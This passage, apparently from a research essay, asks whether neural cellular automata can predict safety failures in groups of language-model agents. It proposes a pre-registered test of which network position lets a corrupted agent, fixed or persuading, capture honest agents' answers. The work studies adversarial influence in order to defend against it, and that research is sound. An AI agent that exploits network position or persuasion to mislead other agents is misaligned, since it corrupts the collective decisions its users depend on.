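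Diffusion of responsibility has no counterpart in the standard NCA either. A coder who notices a fault in someone else's part of the program can decide that it falls outside the assignment, but a cell has no assignment, and its rule responds to whatever its neighbourhood contains. NCA experiments therefore could not have revealed the best-supported cause of unsafe behaviour in these teams.

So far, NCAs have contributed an experimental method in which researchers keep the members fixed, change one thing at a time and measure the whole collective. They have not yet provided evidence about the alignment of language-model agents.

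### A test of transfer

None of the researchers who tested NCAs for repair, agreement, corruption or steering set out to test a claim about aligning AI agents. A direct test would use an NCA to make a prediction and then check it in a group of agents. Capture by a corrupted member is a good subject because it can happen in both kinds of collective and matters for safety. Researchers could test which position in a network gives a corrupted member the most influence.

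Suppose 24 members sit on a network and can exchange messages only along its links. Twenty-three are honest, and each receives a private 0 or 1. Fourteen of these values point to the correct answer and nine to the wrong one, and all the honest members should settle on the majority value. The last member is corrupted and always reports the wrong answer with full confidence. The test would have five steps:

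1. Train ten NCAs on this task, with cells placed on many different networks and a shared rule that reads the average of the neighbours' states. Then freeze them.
2. Choose twelve new networks, such as chains, trees and pairs of clusters joined by one link. Place the corrupted member at each of the 24 positions in turn.
3. For each position v, compute K(v) = W<sub>corrupted</sub>(v) − W<sub>silent</sub>(v), where W is the share of honest members that end with the wrong answer. The second term comes from runs in which the member at v sends nothing, so K measures the effect of false messages alone.
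4. Publish the ranking of positions by K, averaged over the ten NCAs, before running any agents.
5. Repeat the experiment with copies of one frozen language model in place of the honest cells. Each message contains only an answer and a confidence from 0 to 9.

The NCA's prediction has to beat simpler ones. A position's number of links, the number of shortest paths through it, or the weighted-average model of a corrupted cell might predict the position's influence just as well. For each network, the experimenter would calculate how closely each predicted ranking matches the one observed among the agents. The NCA would pass if its ranking came closer than the best of the simpler ones in at least ten of the twelve networks. If the two were equally good, the NCA would pass about 2% of the time.

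With 20 runs per position and condition, ten rounds per run and 300 tokens per message, the agents would process about 830 million tokens. That is a quarter of what one pass through the *Worse Together* scenarios requires, and using a small model would keep the price low. Twenty runs are too few to compare two particular positions reliably, but the ranking uses data from all 288 positions.

The experimenter can then add the missing features one at a time. In a second version, agents write freely, and a language model instructed to persuade the others replaces the fixed false signal. In a third, each honest agent also serves a user who benefits from one of the answers. If the NCA's ranking fails even with fixed messages, there is little reason to trust what NCAs predict about capture. If the ranking holds with fixed messages but fails once agents can argue, the network's shape no longer determines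 who has influence, and experimenters would have to look for weak points in what the agents write instead of in the links between them.
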